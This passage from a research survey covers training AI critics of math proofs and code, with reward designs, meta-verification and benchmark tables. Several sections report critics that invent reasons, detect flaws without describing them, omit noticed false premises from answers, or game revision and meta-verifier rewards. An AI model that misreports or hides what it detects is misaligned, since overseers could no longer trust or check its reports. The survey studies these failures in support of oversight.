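| Supervised stage only | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| CTRL, five rounds of revision | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

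After the supervised stage, the critic's advice helped repair more programs but also broke nearly two in five of those that had worked. Reinforcement learning reduced that to about one in nine but hardly improved the critic's verdicts. Its F1 score for telling passing programs from failing ones, averaged over both groups, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the supervised stage, when the training critiques reflected the test results, and then only to 69.1 with the revision reward.

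The solver also rewrote more of its code when it followed the trained critic's advice. On LiveCodeBench, another set of problems, more of the revised programs passed overall than the originals, but 16.6% of them timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

A revision reward is a noisy measure of a critique, because a solver can misuse good advice or fix an error without help. If a critique leads to a correct revision half the time, an estimate of that rate from five revisions has a standard error of 0.22. Yu and colleagues, who score critiques by comparing the revised responses, warn that five revisions per critique may not be enough.

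In mathematics, a critic can also help by solving the problem and giving away the answer. *DeepCritic* compares its trained critic with others, including a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that often did this despite instructions to stop at the first error. A 7-billion-parameter solver scored 80.0% on 500 MATH problems with the distilled model's critiques and 77.2% with the trained critic's. A revision reward would favour the model that gave away answers, whether or not it was better at finding errors.

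### Judgment first, then advice

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of the revision reward on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter critic. The first was based only on whether the revised answer was right. The second subtracted 1 if the original answer had also been right. The third, a "correction" version, gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer, and 0 for ending with a wrong one.

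None of the three versions produced a good judge. The plain and subtracted versions made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. The correction version made it too aggressive, and its advice fixed more wrong answers but also turned more right ones wrong. In every case, verdicts improved on either right or wrong solutions and got worse on the other.

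A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a solver gets 66% of problems right. One critic approves everything, so the solver keeps all its answers. Another objects to everything, which leads the solver to fix 30% of its wrong answers and spoil 30% of its right ones. Neither critic can tell right from wrong, but their average rewards differ:

| Reward | Approves everything | Objects to everything |
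|---|---|---|
| Revised answer is right | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Revised minus original | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Correction version | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Subtracting the original result does not change how critiques of the same solution rank, because that result is the same for all of them.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns only the verdict reward. The second maximizes

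R_revision + β₁ R_verdict − β₂ KL

KL is a penalty that grows as the critic's output probabilities move away from those it had at the end of the first stage, and β₁ and β₂ are weights. The critic can thus learn to give better advice without losing its judgment. For 7-billion-parameter solvers and critics, the results were:

| Critic | MATH after revision | MATH verdicts right | GSM8K after revision | GSM8K verdicts right |
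|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Supervised only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| CTRL's method | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

After supervised training, the 3-billion-parameter critic got 66.5% of its verdicts right on MATH, and the solver reached 44.2% accuracy after revision. The verdict stage raised these to 78.7% and 45.9%, improving the verdicts much more than the revised answers. The full method reached 82.8% and 48.6%. Skipping the verdict stage but keeping both rewards in the other stage gave 79.7% and 47.6%. Combining the rewards therefore seems to matter more than training on verdicts first, though that also helps.

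Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, use the same order to train a critic of web pages, with a verdict reward that corrects for uneven labels:

D = a_fail + a_pass − 1

Here a_fail is the critic's accuracy on the requirements that the page fails, and a_pass is its accuracy on those the page meets. A critic that approves everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, even if the page meets most of its requirements.

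### Why a good judge can be a poor adviser

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts teaches it when to object, while rewarding it for successful revisions teaches it what to tell a solver. A critic needs to find only one fatal flaw to reject a proof correctly, but giving useful advice may require an idea for a different proof. Advice can also work without a correct diagnosis, for example when a vague objection prompts the solver to start again and the new attempt succeeds.

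*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised training improved one critic's verdicts but not its advice on problems from the 2025 AIME. The accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.5% to 78.9%. The solver got 49.2% right without a critic, 52.1% with the untrained critic's advice, and 51.4% with the trained critic's. Many critiques located the error but offered only vague suggestions or restated the problem.

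They then used a verdict reward, and later added a revision reward given only when the critic correctly rejected a wrong solution. For a weaker solver, accuracy after revision rose from 15.0% with supervised training to 18.5% with the verdict reward and 21.2% with both. For the stronger solver, adding the revision reward raised accuracy by about one point on the 2025 AIME and did not raise it on two other test sets.

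Judging solutions and giving useful advice are overlapping skills. When Xi and colleagues used known answers instead of the critics' verdicts to decide which solutions needed revision, their critic still gave better advice than those trained on revision rewards alone. But learning to solve problems doesn't automatically make a model good at judging solutions. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model trained with rewards for right answers and correct formatting rejected only 21.2% of its own wrong answers. Adding a reward for its judgments raised this to 42.6%, but made it somewhat less accurate at judging right answers.

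Advice also has to suit the solver. When the 7-billion-parameter critic from *Critique-RL* checked a 72-billion-parameter solver on 500 MATH problems, 89.2% of its verdicts were right, but revision raised the solver's accuracy only from 79.1% to 80.3%. CTRL's critic, trained with Qwen2.5-Coder as the solver, helped GPT-4o on CodeContests, but on LiveCodeBench GPT-4o did better after one revision with the untrained critic's advice (35.4%) than with the trained critic's (33.4%). *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem in writing tasks, where the same model sometimes followed a larger critic's feedback less faithfully than a smaller one's.

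## When the verdict and the explanation come apart

A critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, or the wrong verdict despite a good one. In the ticket problem, the solver took 25% of £60 to be £20 when it is £15, so a critic should reject the solution. It could respond in four ways:

| Critique | Verdict on the solution | Verdict is | Explanation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25% of 60 is 15, not 20." | Incorrect | Right | Sound |
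| "Five tickets at £12 cost £50, not £60." | Incorrect | Right | Unsound |
| "25% of 60 is 15, not 20." | Correct | Wrong | Sound |
| "25% of 60 is 20, so every step holds." | Correct | Wrong | Unsound |

The small critic in the Math-Minos experiments sometimes showed the odd-looking behavior in the third row. A critic makes a related mistake when it rejects a valid proof over a real but trivial slip.

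The case in the second row is harder to notice because a test that only compares verdicts with labels counts it as a success. When Kong and colleagues also graded the explanations, the balanced F1 of the models they tested fell by 9 points on average. A critic can also find the faulty step but explain the error incorrectly. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic correctly flagged the third step of a solution about a finite geometric series, but misunderstood the error and arrived at another wrong answer.

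A critic may also detect the false discount but not mention it in its explanation. It then gives the solution a lower score, but an overseer has no written reason for that score to check.

### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this gap between detecting a flaw and describing it. They used GPT-3-style models, which are now many generations old.

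The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Contractors wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages. They also judged whether summaries had flaws, described the flaws, judged whether critiques were valid and helpful, and improved summaries with or without a critique. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

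The models learned from all these examples by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Each model learned every task, so in principle it could also use anything it relied on to judge a summary when it wrote a critique.

The researchers first tested whether the critiques helped people. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries, and those who could see up to eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none. Many of the extra flaws were minor omissions, though they also found more serious ones.

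They might simply have been accepting false critiques. To check, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. The same people later judged what the labellers had found:

| | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

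The labellers found many more of the planted flaws, and the share of valid critiques hardly changed, so they weren't just accepting bad critiques. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Their critiques were still clearly less helpful than people's.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

To compare a model's abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured how good a summary each of them produces:

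- **Generation (G):** The model writes one summary.
- **Discrimination (D):** The model writes two summaries and keeps the one to which it gives the lower probability of having a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** The model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the summary with the less serious valid criticism wins.

One measure of quality was how often people preferred the chosen summary to a single one from the same model. Generating a summary without any selection scores 50% by definition. Always choosing the better of two summaries scores 75%, because half the time the single summary is already the better one, which counts as a tie, or half a win, and the rest of the time the chosen summary wins.

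If D is higher than C, the model's score picks out good summaries better than its critiques do. The researchers call this difference the CD gap. They also measured it on four tasks where a program could check both answers and critiques. In one, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to name a wrong digit and correct it. In another, called 3-SAT, the model assigned true or false to variables to satisfy a list of conditions, and a critique had to name a condition that the assignment broke.

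Discrimination beat critique on summaries and 3-SAT, but critique beat discrimination on addition and on questions about a text. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in critiques. The same model produced both the scores and the critiques, so if its scores were more useful for picking the better summary, they must have reflected information missing from the critiques.

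The model could give a summary a low score without having noticed any specific error to report. The researchers point out that it might instead recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries were often poor.

The measurement could also hide part of the gap, because people filter out invalid critiques before they affect the choice, while nobody corrects the model's score. The researchers suspect that this filtering explains why critique did better than discrimination on some of the simple tasks. The main comparison allowed only one critique per summary. Showing people eight improved their choices, but critique still seemed to fall short of discrimination.

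People also made the quality judgments, and the labelling experiment had shown that people miss many flaws. Another test avoided this problem by pairing honest summaries with deliberately misleading ones. The model's direct score picked out the honest summary more often than its critiques did, even when the researchers sampled many critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful. But the model could rate trivial complaints highly, and it gave a helpfulness score of 0.73 to a critique that only corrected "principals" to "principles".

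A written critique can also identify flaws that a direct score misses. CriticGPT, for example, caught many of the planted bugs that a verdict-only model had confidently missed. A critic that writes before it judges may find a flaw while writing.

### Later signs of silent detection

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for silent detection in solvers. Reasoning models write out their thinking before giving a final answer. The researchers inserted an arithmetic error into the thinking, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. In one case, the model reached $20 in its thinking but gave the correct final answer, $18.

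The three models based on DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently, without correcting the error in their thinking, in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 43% of problems and recovered silently in 20%.

Silent recovery also occurred on newly made problems, where the models were unlikely to have remembered the answers, and when the researchers hid the question after the thinking, which made it harder for the models to ignore their thinking and solve the problem again. Phan and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activations that distinguished these recoveries from ordinary correct answers. Adding it to the activations made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

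The effect nearly disappeared for errors that the models had made themselves. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking on 17.5% of the original GSM8K problems. It then gave the right answer in only about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all the problems. Artificial errors seem to be much easier to detect than natural ones, so the high rates are weak evidence of how often a critic silently notices a real flaw in a proof.

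Sometimes a model states the problem only in its reasoning, which the user may not see. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to false premises in requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model identified the false premise in its reasoning but did not mention it in the final answer. An overseer could catch these omissions by reading the reasoning, but that would not help with the silent recoveries.

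### Why a verdict reward permits invented errors

A critic that detects a flaw but can't describe it has an easy way to earn a verdict reward: it can reject the proof and make up a reason. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show why the reward doesn't prevent this. Let π(r, v | x) be the probability that the critic writes explanation r and verdict v for input x, and let v* be the right verdict. The expected reward is

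Σ_r π(r, v* | x) = π(v* | x)

The expected reward sums over every explanation the critic might write, so it depends only on the probability of the right verdict. If two critics each reject a flawed proof 90% of the time, both have an expected reward of 0.9, even if one always identifies the real gap and the other always makes one up.

Training on verdicts can still improve explanations indirectly, because a careful check makes the right verdict more likely. A critic also loses reward when it rejects a valid proof over an invented error. But if the proof is flawed, the critic loses no reward for rejecting it over an error that isn't there.

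*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models had to choose the better of two responses to a request for advertisements within a limit of 100, which the human experts took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 chose the response that kept to the limit, because the other one exceeded it. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response, but because its heading included "Under 100 Characters" and it used emoji. Overall, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human reasons almost 50% less.

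Rewarding a critic only for the right choice made its reasons agree less with people's. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the reward for the choice by a score for how well its reasons matched the human ones, which raised agreement from 25% to 37%.

### The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2

Meta-verification checks whether the errors named in a critique exist and justify its verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used it in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a critic of mathematical proofs, which later supplied the reward for a solver.

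They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0. The critic had to summarize any problems it found and then give a score on the same scale. Its first reward was

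R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the critic's score, s is the expert's, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A critic that gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 0 therefore earns the full reward, whatever errors it lists.

To close this loophole, experts also rated the critic's critiques, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. If all the errors named in a critique are unfounded, its rating is 0. If only some are unfounded, the rating is 0.5. A critique whose objections are all justified gets 1, unless it misdescribes something or its score doesn't fit the errors it names, in which case it gets 0.5. The new reward is a product:

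R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_score is the 1 − |s′ − s| from before, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. For a proof that the experts scored 0, some possible rewards are:

| The critic | Critic's score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names it and invents another | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invents every error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
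| Finds no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is surprising because the meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept the error analysis of a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof is obviously wrong. The meta-verifier judges only the objections that the critic makes, and the score reward penalizes the critic for missing the error.

This arrangement doesn't penalize every omission. If a proof has two fatal errors, a critic that names only one can still earn the full reward. Other methods check for omissions directly. The instructions for checking critiques in *ScalePRM* include looking for errors the critic overlooked. Sun and colleagues have a model list the important issues before it sees any critique, then rate each critique for true claims, coverage of those issues and support for the verdict. When several critiques reach the right verdict, training favours the one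 with the best rating.

With the product reward, the average rating of DeepSeekMath-V2's critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained equally accurate. These ratings came from the meta-verifier. Because the critic was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, some of the gain could come from learning which flaws it doesn't detect. A stronger test would have experts rate critiques from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

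The unchanged accuracy also suggests that the critic did not need sound reasons to predict the scores. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict improved the verdicts somewhat. Their critic rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, up from 67.3%, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the improvement amounts to a few proofs.

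### Is a critique easier to check than a proof?

Meta-verification is most useful if checking a stated error is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues say that it is, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check errors than to find them. This is intuitively plausible, since a reader who has overlooked the false claim about squares in the rectangle solution can confirm the 3-by-6 counterexample in seconds.

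Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested the idea on research-level proofs with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that the model gives a bad item a higher rejection score than a good one. Random guessing would give 0.5. AUROC was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged whether one proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

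The two figures come from different sets of items, and some proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss. A more informative test is whether splitting the work gives better verdicts on the same proofs. In Nie and colleagues' system, one stage looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller parts of it, and another checks each one. With at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, the system rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 35.9% for a vote among 16 judgments of the whole proof. The researchers chose the cut-off scores using the test proofs, which makes both methods look better than they are.

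In two other studies, models graded explanations mainly by comparing them with human ones. The model that Kong and colleagues used agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, and Wang and colleagues got almost the same ratings from a weaker model as from a stronger one. These results are weaker evidence for meta-verification than they look, because a meta-verifier checking a new proof has no human explanation to compare against.

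Some evidence also counts against the idea. In Saunders and colleagues' study, labellers agreed about which of two critiques was better only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about which of two summaries was better. But which critique is more helpful is partly a matter of taste, more so than whether a proof contains an error.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or an internal contradiction, that a checker with limited time can confirm. The 3-by-6 rectangle would count as a witness. A complaint that a long argument omits a crucial step is harder to check, because the checker may have to work out whether the step is obvious.

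The advantage also applies only to errors that someone has pointed out. A checker would have to examine the whole proof again to confirm a critique that reports no errors.

### Where the chain of checkers ends

A meta-verifier can make mistakes too, and so could any model added to check it. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the checking ultimately depends on the experts who scored proofs and rated critiques. The meta-verifier learns from their judgments to rate critiques they never read, so it can also learn any mistakes they make consistently.

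Shao and colleagues later reduced the need for human labelling. For each new proof, the critic wrote many critiques, and the meta-verifier checked those that reported errors. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score passed this check, the researchers gave the proof that score. If no critique contained a confirmed error, they gave it a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

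The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. Still, if the critic misses a flaw every time, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next critic learns to accept such proofs. The experts' earlier labels can't correct this if they contain no examples of that kind of flaw.

Nie and colleagues' training labels also depend on known results. If a solution was valid, every error proposed for it counted as unfounded or minor. If it was invalid, a model given a reference answer judged each proposed error five times, and the error counted as serious if at least three judgments agreed. After training, the method can check errors in problems without a reference answer, but the training itself requires reference answers.

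### A true critique may not explain the verdict

Suppose a critic rejects the ticket solution because its style resembles that of bad solutions in the critic's training data. It identifies the false discount only afterward, when it writes the critique. The critique is true, but it doesn't report what caused the verdict.

Someone who only wants to know whether this solution is correct can check the discount and ignore what caused the critic's verdict. The cause matters for predicting the critic's later verdicts, since the critic might accept the same error in a more polished solution. A meta-verifier can't detect that cause, because it receives only the problem, the solution and the critique.

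One way to test whether a critic's verdict depends on the error it named is to correct that error and see whether the verdict changes. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) reports a similar test with pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. In many pairs, models judged both notes to be wrong. In 70% of these pairs, on average across 15 models, they cited the faulty sentence in the note with the error, so their explanation would look sound to anyone who saw only that note. In 38% of the pairs, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes, so they objected to it whether or not it contained the error.

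## Which errors in mathematical solutions each design catches and misses

Two critics with the same overall accuracy can miss different errors. One might catch every wrong sum but overlook a case that a proof never considers. Five test cases help show these differences: an arithmetic slip, a misread condition, a right answer reached by invalid steps, a proof with a missing case, and a valid solution by an unusual method, which a critic should accept. Few experiments test these cases separately, so most of the evidence comes from tests that mix many kinds of error.

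### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open-weight models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. Three annotators had to agree, and up to two more joined if the first three did not. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which the annotators still did not reach agreement, so the test leaves out many of the solutions that are hardest to judge.

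The score is a balanced F1. A critic gets credit for an invalid solution only if it identifies the first wrong step, so rejecting the solution because of a later step counts as a miss.

At launch, the test compared verdict-only step critics with general models that had no training as critics. A prompt told these models to write a critique and then name the first wrong step. Here are some of the scores:

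| Judge | Writes a critique | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd critic | No | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | No | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | No | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | Yes | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Yes | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | Yes | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
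| o1-mini, prompted | Yes | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best prompted models beat all the verdict-only critics. Zheng and colleagues think that reasoning before judging helped, but these models were also better at mathematics to begin with. However, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 19.9 when prompted to write critiques and 56.5 after training as a verdict-only critic, so for a model of that size, training mattered more than writing critiques. Newer models have replaced every model in the table.

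### The same labels with and without written reasons

A fairer comparison gives both designs the same starting model and the same labels. She and colleagues trained their generative critic from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with labels from PRM800K, as Zheng and colleagues had done for their verdict-only critic. These are the results on ProcessBench, before the generative critic's preference training:

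| Problems | First wrong step found, verdict-only | First wrong step found, generative | Valid solutions accepted, verdict-only | Valid solutions accepted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 66.2% | 95.3% | 92.7% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 60.3% | 90.1% | 88.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 48.6% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 40.1% | 86.1% | 75.5% |

The generative critic found 10 to 13 percentage points more of the errors on every set. On the two olympiad sets, it also rejected about 10 points more of the valid solutions. A stricter score threshold would have had the same two effects on the verdict-only critic, so the gain on those sets is smaller than it looks. On GSM8K and MATH, the generative critic rejected few additional valid solutions. It also benefited from training analyses written by a 70-billion-parameter model and from averaging ten analyses to score each step.

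*ScalePRM* reports the opposite result. Its critics all started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and were trained on labels from a larger model that judged each step 16 times. The version that gives only step verdicts scored higher on ProcessBench than the version that gives a reason before each verdict (67.5 versus 65.7). The gap was wider when the labels came from a single check instead of 16 (63.9 versus 59.8).

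Writing out reasons therefore doesn't automatically improve a small critic's verdicts. A critic that learns to write reasons also learns to write bad ones, which can lead it to wrong verdicts. Better or more labels can matter at least as much. The verdict-only 7-billion-parameter critic from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5, ahead of the 70.4 that She and colleagues reached after preference training.

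The same-label pair also took a test that sorts errors by type. For most of its 6,216 cases, Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, had GPT-4o insert a chosen kind of error into a valid solution from PRM800K. The scores run up to 100 and are meant to offset a critic's general tendency to accept or reject. The human scores come from Song and colleagues, and the critics' scores from She and colleagues:

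| What the critic has to handle | Verdict-only | Generative | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 62.1 | 70.1 | 84.8 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 59.4 | 62.7 | 85.0 |
| A missing condition or premise | 52.9 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| A true statement subtly altered | 64.0 | 67.4 | 82.1 |
| Circular reasoning | 47.8 | 64.7 | 81.7 |
| A different valid solution | 99.8 | 98.3 | 96.2 |

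The generative critic did better on every kind of error. Its lead was largest on circular reasoning, where a critic has to recognize that a step only returns to an earlier one. Both critics did far worse than people. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a solver's own. Some labels are also wrong, since volunteers who reviewed a tenth of the cases approved only about 92% of the alterations.

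### Solutions by stronger models

The solvers in ProcessBench were weak by today's standards, and critics' high scores on their errors don't carry over to the errors of better solvers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent olympiad and Putnam problems, most of them open-ended. Specialists spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it rested on an earlier error, even if its own logic was fine, and counted a solution as valid only if every step was correct.

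The filtered verdict-only critic's 72-billion-parameter version had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. On the same task here it scored 37.3. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to write critiques, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. This table includes those two and some stronger models:

| Judge | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Balanced F1 for the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 85.7% | 93.7% | 69.7 |
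| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 81.0% | 90.5% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 88.1% | 79.7% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 97.6% | 58.9% | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 97.6% | 16.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, verdict-only | 55.6% | 78.0% | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, verdict-only | 17.6% | 95.9% | 8.4 |

Weak prompted models approved nearly everything, while the verdict-only critics rejected most invalid solutions, but often without having found the error. The 72-billion-parameter critic flagged only 22% of the wrong steps and about 10% of the correct ones. One flagged step is enough to reject a solution, and the solutions had nine steps on average. If a critic flagged one correct step in ten at random, it would accept a valid nine-step solution only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). It would also reject some invalid solutions only because it had flagged a correct step.

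Pandit and colleagues probably scored the prompted models and the verdict-only critics on different sets of solutions. The percentages for the prompted models fit a set of 42 valid and 158 invalid solutions, while those for the larger verdict-only critic fit 18 valid and 82 invalid ones. The verdict-only critics were also smaller and older than GPT-5, so the table can't isolate the effect of writing a critique. It does show that the best step critics available in late 2025 were not good enough to check olympiad solutions by strong solvers.

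### Judging advanced proofs

The largest expert-labelled test of proof checking covered here, published by Kong and colleagues in July 2026, has 888 model-written proofs for problems from university examinations, doctoral qualifying examinations, textbooks and a contest for college students. Experts judged each proof and located and explained any errors. To keep the test hard, the team had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open-weight model, judge candidate proofs several times and favoured those on which its verdicts varied. Models would probably do better at checking an ordinary mix of proofs, and the selection may have hurt Intern-S2's own results most.

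Every judge in the benchmark writes out a check before its verdict, so the results cannot rank verdict-only critics against generative ones. The models had no reference solution. In the last column, a second model compared each explanation with the experts':

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs with explanations graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
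| GPT-5.5, high effort | 78.4% | 73.8% | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7 |

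No model did well on both valid and invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught almost three quarters of the invalid proofs but rejected a fifth of the valid ones. Labs have since released stronger models.

Grading the explanations lowered the score on invalid proofs by 12.3 points on average. This drop understates how many explanations were faulty, because a correct rejection still earned half a point if its explanation was poor, and three quarters of a point if it found the fatal error but missed lesser ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting averaged 0.75 points per correct rejection. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.92, perhaps because the few invalid proofs it rejected had more obvious errors.

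For scoring, a proof also counts as invalid if its only defect is a recoverable one, such as a notation slip. Some false acceptances are therefore harmless. Kong and colleagues sorted those of two models by the error that the model had missed:

| Missed error | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Calculation error | 15 | 32 |
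| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Reasoning errors (leaps, circular arguments, false statements and miscalculations) and structural errors (incomplete arguments and wrong references) make up 88% of GPT-5.5's false acceptances and 84% of Intern-S2's. These percentages don't show how likely a model is to overlook a given kind of error. Logical leaps, for example, may head the list partly because solvers make so many of them. The two models' columns can still be compared, since both judged the same proofs. GPT-5.5 missed about a third as many misread problems and incomplete arguments as Intern-S2, and about half as many logical leaps and calculation errors.

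GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these it was too strict, objecting to conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant choices of notation. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told models to judge conservatively when a step was plausible but under-justified. However, Intern-S2 had the same prompt and rejected only 17 valid proofs.

A much smaller audit had a better result for accepted proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepted a proof in theoretical computer science if at least two of three GPT-5.5 judgments passed it. One author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. The error rate could still be substantial, because even if a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time. The audit also didn't measure how often the judges rejected valid proofs.

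### Proving and checking are different skills

For 31 of the doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues compared how well each model wrote proofs with how well it judged 91 proofs by others. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Proving skill correlated at 0.784 with the score on invalid proofs, −0.492 with accepting valid ones, and only 0.214 with balanced F1. Only the first figure is clearly more than chance, because there were just eleven entries, two of them the same model at different settings.

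So better provers caught more errors, but some were also too strict. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was the best prover on these problems but accepted 53% of the valid proofs. GLM-5.2 ranked seventh as a prover but had the best balanced F1.

A model can also miss kinds of errors that it rarely makes. Of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs in the proof-writing test, one failed mainly because of a calculation error and one because the argument was incomplete. As a judge, it missed 15 calculation errors and 14 incomplete arguments.

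Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that checking is easier than solving. In their tests, models judged more of the steps in their own solutions correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approves every step judges correctly the same share that it wrote correctly, so doing better than that takes very little skill.

### What training changed

Kong and colleagues also turned Intern-S2 into a trained critic and measured the effect of each change on 94 proofs held out of training:

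| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for right verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
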